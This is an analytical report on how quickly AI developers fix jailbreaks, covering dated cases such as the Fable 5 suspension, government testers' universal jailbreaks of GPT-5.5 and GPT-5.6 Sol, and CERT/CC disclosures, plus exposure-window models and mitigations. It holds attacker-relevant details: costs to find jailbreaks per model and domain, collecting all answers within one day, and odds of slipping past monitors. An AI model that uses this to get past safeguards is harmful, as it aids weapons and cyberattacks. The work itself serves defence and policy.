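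Running the saved jailbreaks before a release takes little work compared with finding them. DeepSeek could have pasted a prompt that was already on social media into V4-Pro and discovered that the V3.2 jailbreak worked on it.

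## Dated cases, from discovery to fix

AI developers don't publish regular figures on how long they take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither governments nor the public can tell how quickly companies respond. The only observed intervals between discovery and fix come from a few cases in which a finder, a developer or a government published some of the dates. The most fully documented case is a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which turned into a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

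### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small number of trusted partners. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after the launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that caused the trouble. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Neither the date Amazon discovered the jailbreak nor the date Anthropic first heard of it is public.

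The US government learned of Amazon's report and acted on it that Friday, 12 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS says the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

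On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks.

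### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic has called the finding minor from the start. On 12 June it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. By the end of the month it had tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

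The government has explained itself much less. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. The administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Officials did not specify the harm they feared in either remark.

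CNAS's account of the days before the order is less favourable to Anthropic. CNAS says that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic believed the government had seen one potential jailbreak. If CNAS is right, Anthropic had some warning before the order, but it's unclear whether that was hours or days.

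Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Someone who uses a jailbreak to find easy flaws might also use it to find hard ones, and Fable 5 without its safeguards is much better at finding those than Opus 4.8. Officials may have worried about this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but its post describes no tests on harder targets.

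On the other hand, Anthropic reports that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards favourably. This is awkward for the government's case because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. However, strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

The fix is a little odd if Anthropic is right about the severity. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix would barely hinder an attacker, while programmers with harmless requests would get a weaker model more often.

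### How much of the delay was the fix

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, but the fix probably took less time. Anthropic hasn't published when the new classifier was ready. In 2025, it expected to resolve many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. If the work on Fable 5 began on 12 June and took the full ten days, the classifier would have been ready on 22 June, and the controls would have stayed in place for another eight days. The work may have taken longer than usual because Anthropic was reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government at the same time.

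Negotiation seems to have determined the date of Fable 5's return more than engineering did. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards, and a better classifier on Fable 5 couldn't settle any concern about that model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments Anthropic lists are mostly about the future. They include earlier access for government testers to new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research, none of which was necessary to block Amazon's technique.

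The exposure window was much shorter than the dispute. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days before the suspension, and probably only a few people knew the technique. Switching off the model was an interim mitigation that immediately stopped the jailbreak on Fable 5, but it also blocked every harmless request.

Anthropic could have checked whether anyone else had used the technique in those three days. It had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so the relevant conversations should have been available throughout the suspension. Its June posts don't mention such a search. Its September threat report found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models.

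The case is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic would fix a jailbreak on a model that is still in use. Because Fable 5 was switched off, the company had no need to deploy a crude fix and refine it later. But it had a strong commercial reason to hurry, since by its own account hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

### Jailbreaks found by government testers

Most other dated cases come from government institutes that test models for developers. In December 2025 Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested. For some models, the time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. These figures measure how long experts need to find a jailbreak, not how long it then keeps working.

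The UK institute and CAISI worked with Anthropic for about a year before the company described the results in September 2025. They attacked several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after the models' release. During critical phases the testers and Anthropic were in contact every day. Daily contact should nearly eliminate the noticing stage, because a tester can tell an engineer about a jailbreak on the day it first works.

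Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak. The testers had also recently built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote that it was using this jailbreak to improve its safeguards, which suggests that the fix wasn't finished. It gave no dates for individual findings, so we can't calculate how long any of them went unfixed.

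#### GPT-5.5

The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. It drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks the model carried out as an agent. CNAS dates the discovery to April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that the company then updated its safeguards several times.

The institute could not confirm that the updates worked because a configuration problem in the version it received prevented it from testing the final safeguards. OpenAI therefore released the model without knowing whether the institute's jailbreak still worked. Other outside testers had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified from their work. Those results did not establish whether it would also block the institute's attack.

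#### Fable 5

The same institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Anthropic said on 12 June and again on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Both this and the institute's result can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. But a jailbreak that keeps working through agentic tasks could be more useful to an attacker than one that gets short answers to a wider range of questions. Anthropic didn't mention a fix for the institute's jailbreak in its June posts, even though it sounds more serious than the technique that led to the suspension.

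#### GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model when it launched on 9 July 2026, went through several rounds of testing at the UK institute, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking.

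The stakes were higher than in Amazon's report on Fable 5. In a separate capability test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had earlier cited an estimate that this simulation would take a human expert 20 hours. Real networks are larger and better defended, but a jailbroken model with this ability would still be useful to a criminal.

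By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported, though the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI may have fixed each reported jailbreak before the public could use the model. But a skilled team could apparently find some universal jailbreak within a day throughout the testing, and probably on launch day too.

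OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks also shows the difference between blocking one attack and blocking a kind of attack. The company used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the search, and tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
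| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before extra mitigations | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after extra mitigations | 0% |

The final 0% applies only to that one attack. The institute's repeated success suggests that many others were available, at least to people with its access. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the system that checks conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Criminals would have none of this and would probably need more time. Every attack in FAR.AI's standard set failed on GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

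Four private testing organisations had similar access to the safeguards from 3 June. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found, so each of those fixes took at most 36 days. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They gave no dates, and the jailbreak may have been one of the UK institute's.

The US government treated the two companies very differently. It shut off Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. About a week after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, although British government testers expected to find more universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI had blocked the known ones before the public launch. It had also been under pressure to go slowly, including a request, reported by DW, to limit the model to vetted partners. Even so, the GPT-5.6 results support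 Anthropic's warning in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

### Jailbreaks reported through CERT/CC

Two older cases went through CERT/CC. In November 2024 the researcher Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o that he called Time Bandit. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, he contacted OpenAI soon afterwards, and the company referred him to BugCrowd, a firm that runs bug bounties. SC Media reports that he turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

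Kuszmar discovered the jailbreak in November, 16 to 45 days before CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December, depending on the day he found it. CERT/CC published the case on 30 January 2025, 45 days after notifying OpenAI and 61 to 90 days after the discovery. OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak by then, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which doesn't date the fix or report a test of it.

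CERT/CC had confirmed the jailbreak itself. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the prompt, displayed a message that it broke the usage policy, and then answered it anyway. One of OpenAI's safeguards was evidently detecting the attack without stopping the answer, so the company might have discovered the problem in its own records before anyone reported it.

The other case involved two jailbreaks that each worked on many companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. Kuszmar reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for its Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days to respond before publication, Meta had 38 and X had 17. Even if the first companies fixed the jailbreaks promptly, people could still have used them on Grok for weeks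 before CERT/CC notified X.

It is hard to tell which companies fixed what. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that various companies provided statements and changed their services, but it lists six of the seven notified companies as having sent no statement, with their status "Unknown". The seventh, DeepSeek, replied after three weeks that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected", although it also lists DeepSeek's chatbot among those the jailbreaks worked on.

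### The observed windows

The table lists these cases and the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. "By" means that the event happened on or before that date, which is usually when somebody published a document about it.

| Case | Found | Reported to developer | First mitigation | Fix | Independent retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit, ChatGPT-4o | November 2024 | Soon after discovery by the finder; 16 December 2024 by CERT/CC | Unknown | By 30 January 2025 | Unknown |
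| Two jailbreaks of many chatbots | Unknown | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | Unknown | By 25 April 2025 at some companies | Unknown |
| Government testers' jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | By 12 September 2025 | By 12 September 2025 | Unknown | Some by 12 September 2025, at least one apparently unfinished | Testing continued, no result for each fix |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, Grok | September 2025 | October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | The finder's 2026 tests found Grok much more resistant |
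| UK institute's jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | By 23 April 2026 | Unknown | Updates by 23 April 2026, effect unconfirmed | Prevented by a configuration problem |
| UK institute's jailbreak, Fable 5 | By 9 June 2026 | By 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon's jailbreak, Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | By 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026, model switched off | Live on 1 July 2026 | CAISI tested the new safeguards by 30 June 2026 |
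| Private testers' jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 | 3 June to 9 July 2026 | Same period | Unknown | By 9 July 2026 | Unknown |
| UK institute's jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol | By 9 July 2026 | By 9 July 2026 | Unknown | Specific jailbreaks by 9 July 2026 | New jailbreaks in every round |

Amazon's case is the only one with a known date for the first mitigation, which was a government order. It is also the only case where outsiders are known to have tested the final safeguards and approved of them, though the figure of over 99% comes from Anthropic itself.

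Where the dates set a limit, the time from report to fix was at most 36 days for the private testers' jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, 45 days for Time Bandit after CERT/CC's notice, and 50 days for the first companies to fix the two shared jailbreaks after being notified in March 2025. The fix for Amazon's jailbreak went live 19 days after the order. The true times may be much shorter, because a company could have deployed a fix weeks before anyone wrote about it. They could also be longer, because almost nobody checked that the fixes worked.

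Developers probably fix a well-publicised jailbreak, at least partly, within days to several weeks. Software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, which is the same order of magnitude. The jailbreak cases are too few and too different to average, and some of the fixes came before launch, when only a small group could use the model. Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick fix, as the persistence of the "Do Anything Now" prompts in 2023 showed.

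The cases in the table don't show how long private jailbreaks last, because somebody reported each one, and most of the finders were professionals who wanted the developer to know. Dates can be missing even for jailbreaks that researchers know about. Hall reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5, but none of them has a public fix date.

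## How long a window can be tolerated

Developers seem to fix well-publicised jailbreaks within days to several weeks. Whether that is fast enough depends on how often new jailbreaks appear, how long each one keeps working, how many capable attackers obtain it, how long they need the model for, and how much the model adds to what they could do without it. Nobody has good measurements of all five, so the inputs to the calculations below are illustrative unless they have a source.

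### How often some jailbreak is open

Suppose serious jailbreaks of a model appear at random, at an average rate of r per day, and each stays open for w days on average. The average number open at any moment is r × w, and the share of time with at least one open is 1 − exp(−rw).

| A new jailbreak appears every | Share of time exposed if each stays open 1 day | 5 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
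| 60 days | 2% | 8% | 39% |
| 20 days | 5% | 22% | 78% |
| 6 days | 15% | 57% | 99% |

The share of time a model is exposed depends only on the product of r, the rate of new jailbreaks, and w, the time taken to fix each one, so halving either one reduces exposure by the same amount. When jailbreaks appear often, their windows overlap, and fixing one may leave another open. A developer could therefore meet a five-day target for every fix and still have an exposed model more than half the time.

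Anthropic forecast in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If each one stayed available for five days, a new one could appear about every 22 to 47 days without exceeding that forecast.

The right value of r also depends on the attacker. Someone who hears about only one in ten of the jailbreaks in the table's first row gets a new one every 600 days. With five-day windows, that person has a working jailbreak less than 1% of the time. A skilled attacker who can find jailbreaks independently may have one far more often than any public count suggests.

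### Whether an attacker has time to finish

A jailbreak that works for only an afternoon doesn't help someone who needs the model for two weeks. Suppose window lengths are exponentially distributed with an average of w days, so that many are short and a few are long. The share of windows lasting at least t days is then exp(−t/w). If the average is five days, about 14% of windows are long enough for a task that needs ten days of access, and about 95% are long enough for one that needs six hours.

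If a new jailbreak appears every 60 days, or about six times a year, the number of windows long enough for each task is:

| Average window | Windows a year long enough for a 10-day task | For a 6-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Practically none | 0.02 |
| 1 day | 0.0003 | 4.7 |
| 5 days | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 30 days | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Cutting the average window from five days to one almost eliminates the chance of finishing a ten-day task in a single window, but hardly changes the chance of finishing a six-hour task.

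The average time to a fix can hide the long windows that matter most. A developer that fixes nine jailbreaks in a day each and a tenth in 41 days averages five days, but the 41-day window leaves plenty of time for a ten-day task. A limit on the slowest fixes would protect people better than a limit on the average.

An attacker may also pause when one jailbreak is fixed and resume when the next is found. Then the share of time the system is exposed matters more than the length of any one window. Someone who can use every jailbreak would accumulate ten days of access in about four months at 8% exposure, under four weeks at 39%, and about 20 months at 2%.

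### From windows to expected harm

For a long project such as building a weapon, the expected harm in a year is roughly the product of five numbers: the number of jailbreaks that appear, the number of capable attackers who get each one, the share of windows that last long enough for the project, how much the model raises the chance of success, and the damage a success would do.

Suppose six jailbreaks appear in a year and one in 20 reaches somebody ready to use it for a weapon. Suppose also that the project needs ten days of access, the model raises the chance of success by two percentage points, and a success would kill 100,000 people. If every window lasted at least ten days, the expected toll would be 600 deaths a year (6 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 100,000). With an average window of five days, it would be about 81.

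The same calculation can start from the harm that people are willing to accept. If H is the largest expected harm they would accept in a year and M is the expected harm in a year if every window were long enough, the longest tolerable average window is t / ln(M/H). Keeping the expected toll to ten deaths a year requires an average window of at most about 2.4 days, and keeping it to one death requires at most about 1.6 days.

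Making the standard ten times stricter therefore lowers the limit by less than a day, and so does having ten times as many attackers. This helps because nobody knows how many attackers there are. The limit depends much more on how long they need access. If the project needed one day of access instead of ten, the limit for ten deaths would fall from 2.4 days to under six hours. These results assume that long windows are as rare as the exponential pattern implies, and that attackers don't resume with the next jailbreak. The first assumption would fail if a report went unread for months.

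Ordinary cybercrime needs a different calculation, because a criminal who needs only a few hours can attack again the next day. Suppose 50 criminals use each jailbreak and each makes one attempt a day. If the model raises the chance of success by ten percentage points and a success costs the victim $200,000, the jailbreak causes $1 million of extra damage for every day it stays open. If there are six jailbreaks a year and $12 million of extra annual damage is tolerable, each window can last two days. Ten times as many criminals would cut that to under five hours.

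### Why biology and cyber set different limits

If Anthropic is right that a non-expert would need a model's help for weeks or months to build a biological weapon, fixing jailbreaks within a few days could prevent nearly all the harm, because almost nobody would finish in time. But such a weapon could be so destructive that even a small chance of someone building one is hard to accept.

No realistic repair time is short enough to prevent the first cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, so even a serious break-in might take a day or less. A faster fix still helps, because each day cut from the repair time prevents roughly a day's worth of crime. Victims can often recover from a cyberattack by restoring their data, although an attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people.

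Defenders also have little time to react. For software flaws that attackers have exploited, the median time from disclosure to the first trusted evidence of an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026, according to figures from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, reproduced in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). Such figures vary with the method, and VulnCheck's median is 80 days, but a company can't count on patching before someone attacks. *Certifying Ghosts* acknowledges that the data do not prove AI caused the change.

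The difference between biology and cyber has exceptions. Someone planning to disable a power grid might need a model's help for months, while an attacker with explosives might need only a few answers. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards protect less well against threats that need relatively little guidance, though it considers such threats less likely. The developer should base the limit on how long the particular attack takes, or on the shortest plausible time if it isn't sure.

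The number of capable attackers also differs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members to use them for troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Many more people are willing to carry out such attacks than are able to, but a model that can teach novices increases the number who are able.

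Long projects also help the defender because every request is another chance to notice the attacker. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considers how a company could manage misuse of its hosted models without first solving the problem of jailbreaks. Suppose monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful request. Someone who needs 60 answers would have about a 5% chance of getting them all unnoticed, while someone who needs five would have a 77% chance. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again.

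### Collecting every answer in a day

A weapons project may take six months of laboratory work, but an attacker with a jailbreak that works on every question could ask them all in one day, save the answers and work offline. A fix the next morning wouldn't stop the attacker from using those answers. In the formula above, t is the time during which the attacker needs access, so a limit based on the length of the whole project would be far too long.

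Anthropic thinks an attacker with months to spend is much more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from one short session. A novice can't easily predict what will go wrong, and can't ask a saved plan for help when something does. Anthropic is not confident about this, but it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis.

There is some evidence that collecting answers takes time. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons questions, participants who already had seven of the eight answers still needed at least three hours of active work to get the last one. At three hours each, 40 answers would take 120 hours. The participants also had an automated grader to rate their answers, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

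But those jailbreaks needed a lot of adjustment for each question. With a jailbreak that works unchanged on any question, 40 answers might take an afternoon. The challenge also tested an early version of the classifiers, and jailbreaks have changed since. Many successful jailbreaks in 2025 produced less detailed answers than an unprotected model would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research which found that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

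One response is to limit how much anyone can collect. If an account could get only three answers on dangerous subjects per day, 60 answers would take 20 days, and a fix within two days would again stop most of the project. But the system can count only the requests it recognises as dangerous, and a jailbreak may hide the danger. A limit on all biology questions would be harder to get round but would annoy students and researchers. Attackers could also open more accounts unless the company checks identities.

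Without such limits, a developer should assume that someone can exploit a universal weapons jailbreak within a day. The developer can't promise to notice, confirm and fix every one that quickly, so it also has to make these jailbreaks rare and keep attackers from getting them.

### A safety case with a deadline

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) showed how a developer could build one around the time it takes to respond to a jailbreak. Their hypothetical developer has to show that the expected harm its AI assistant adds per year through one kind of attack by novices is below some threshold. The paper defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

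The developer starts by measuring how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests representative of what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get useful answers to them. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of effort. The developer doesn't ban red team accounts during this test, but it adds the time an attacker would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

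The next step converts effort into risk. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the assistant and for an assistant without safeguards. It then adds the red team's evasion time to the second curve, since safeguards make the same progress take longer. The assistant's added risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The published formula for the case with no assistant uses the curve for the unprotected one, which looks like a misprint.)

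As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 20 days, and half of them would persist long enough to finish. Safeguards raise that to 50 days, and only 10% would finish. Without any assistant, 5% would finish.

| | People who finish each year | Expected successes | Added by the assistant |
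|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A public universal jailbreak removes the extra 30 days, so the risk moves from the bottom row towards the middle one. The shift takes time because people still have to do the 20 days of work. Clymer and colleagues simulated this delay. In their example, the annual rate of expected harm crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

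The hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after launch and lets it search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. When the results suggest that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. That fits within the simulated three months and leaves about two for noticing the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues stress that one month is an arbitrary placeholder, and that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

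The main strength of this approach is that it ties the allowed response time to an explicit estimate of harm. A developer that claims a month is fast enough has to state how many attackers it expects and how long they need, so others can dispute those numbers.

Some of the assumptions are weak, though. One is that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and wouldn't benefit from more. In the example, experts judge that three per day is enough. Without this assumption, a novice might collect all the answers in one day, and the three months could shrink to very little. The hypothetical developer also retrains its models and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, so the safety case depends on catching an attacker's jailbreak after only a few answers.

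The model also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same when a jailbreak appears, but news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would never have tried otherwise. The model treats time as the only thing the assistant changes, although the assistant might also give a nervous beginner confidence or reduce the equipment they have to buy. The example covers only novices, so a developer would need a separate argument for experts and organised groups.

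Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or happen faster than a developer can respond, a group that includes many cyberattacks.

### When a fast response is enough

Peng and colleagues, whose benchmark tested defences that adapt to a few examples, say such defences would prevent real harm only if the developer identifies new jailbreaks before malicious people exploit them. This is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to the attackers'. The developer also has to update its system quickly, and the fix has to work against variants.

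The tolerable window also depends on the type of harm. Fast fixes work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs many exchanges to do harm. If a single answer could directly cause serious harm, Peng and colleagues think rapid response alone may be inadequate.

The tolerable window may also depend on what people do first with a new jailbreak. If they usually try it on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, the developer may catch it before anyone uses it for something dangerous. This is plausible for hobbyists who post their successes online, but a careful attacker has no reason to use a secret jailbreak on something so minor.

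Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) seems to accept that short windows will occur. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends a strong case that safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". A jailbreak that works for two days doesn't give an attacker sustained access, though two days might be enough to get everything they need. For models that could help create new weapons as deadly as COVID-19 or worse, the policy recommends a higher standard, under which even well-funded teams should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. It doesn't set a number of days for either standard. Anthropic expects to meet the lower one continuously but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

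### The price of finding another jailbreak

All these calculations assume that an attacker who loses one jailbreak has to wait for another. On some models, finding a replacement is easy. In July 2026 tests described by Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four leading models and counted how many worked as universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. Sixty-three, or about one in 16, worked on Grok 4.5, and 18 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced tester then chose 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

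FAR.AI calculated its headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find just one and confirm that it works. They assumed the attacker would try each candidate on eight requests, drop it if fewer than half succeeded, and test the remaining candidates on about a hundred requests.

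| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

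The $206 for cyberattacks on Grok is much higher than the $24 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, mainly because the higher figure includes the cost of confirming a jailbreak and adjusts for successes that are near-copies of each other. An attacker who skipped the eight-request screening would spend $954. Changing these assumptions affected the prices but not the ranking of the models.

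At these prices, fixing jailbreaks one at a time barely protects a model. If xAI blocked a cyber jailbreak within a day, someone with FAR.AI's tools could spend about $200 more to find another. In practice, the window stays open until the developer improves its safeguards against the whole class of attack. A developer's repair times probably deserve little attention until it has done so.

Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it calculated that an attacker would probably have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists among the combinations it sampled from. A determined novice could afford this under Clymer and colleagues' definition, which allows up to $30,000. An attacker might also use methods that adapt to the model's replies, and FAR.AI left such methods out of this test.

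Biology was the only domain in which the random search found nothing on any of the four models, so a new biology jailbreak might give people help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Someone with a chemical weapons jailbreak for Fable 5, by contrast, could already have got help from Grok, probably a less capable model, for about $100. Developers should therefore tolerate a shorter window for biology jailbreaks. The biology result is somewhat uncertain, though, because the automated judge missed a third of the successful biology attacks in a sample checked by people.

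### What to do when a window exceeds its limit

When a jailbreak is too harmful to leave open until a fix is deployed, the developer has to reduce the danger another way. It can block more requests, serve only verified users, send risky requests to a weaker model, or switch the model off. The right choice depends on whether its systems can still recognise the dangerous requests, how much the restriction would disrupt ordinary use, and how soon the fix will be ready.

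Wider blocking is usually the least disruptive stopgap. On a service with ten million requests a day, refusing another 0.1% affects about 10,000 of them, while suspending the model affects all ten million. Engineers can also reverse wider blocking quickly. But it doesn't help against a jailbreak whose requests the classifier scores as harmless.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, has the same limitation, but it is less disruptive than refusing them. A developer could therefore send all requests about a whole subject, such as virology, to the weaker model for a week or two, provided attackers can't use the jailbreak to get dangerous help from that model either.

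Restricting a capability to verified users can block a jailbreak that nobody has recognised yet. If only people who have proved their identity and their need can use a model for advanced biology, an unverified attacker can't try even a perfect jailbreak there. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that such a system could fix two problems with uniform rules, which refuse legitimate experts too often and attackers not often enough. The title is too optimistic, because criminals can steal a verified user's password, some experts are dangerous themselves, and a student or independent researcher may struggle to prove a legitimate need.

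Verification also takes time to set up. A developer that starts checking identities on the day it learns of a jailbreak would lock out nearly everyone for weeks. If it had already verified the biologists and security researchers among its users, it could restrict access within hours without interrupting their work. A developer would therefore be sensible to build the system before an emergency, even if it never has to make verification compulsory.

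Suspending the model immediately stops every jailbreak of it, known or unknown. Suspension makes sense when the jailbreak is already public, the harm could be catastrophic and fast, and neither blocking nor verification can contain it. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper can restrict access as a last resort, and their argument would fail without this option because some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic has said it would consider costly measures if serious public jailbreaks became far more common than it expected, and a suspension would be one of the costliest.

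The main argument against suspending a model is that it harms all the legitimate users to stop a few attackers, as happened when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. Those users include people who defend computer networks or develop vaccines. Suspension also can't retrieve answers that an attacker has already saved. Because attackers can move to other companies' models, suspension is most worthwhile for a model that is well ahead of its competitors in the dangerous skill.

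A developer can limit disruption by suspending only part of the service. If a cyber jailbreak is dangerous mainly because it keeps working throughout long agentic tasks, the developer could disable those tasks for unverified users and leave ordinary chat running. This would slow attackers, which may be enough when the fix is only a few days away.

Developers should choose the trigger for each measure in advance, because they will have commercial reasons to wait once a jailbreak appears. For instance, a company could decide to restrict advanced biology to verified users if a confirmed universal biology jailbreak is public and no tested fix is live within 24 hours, and to suspend the model if it can't restrict access. The 24-hour limit is based on how long someone might need to collect a set of answers, and better evidence about that time would justify a different limit.

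## Deadlines for fixing, reporting and publishing

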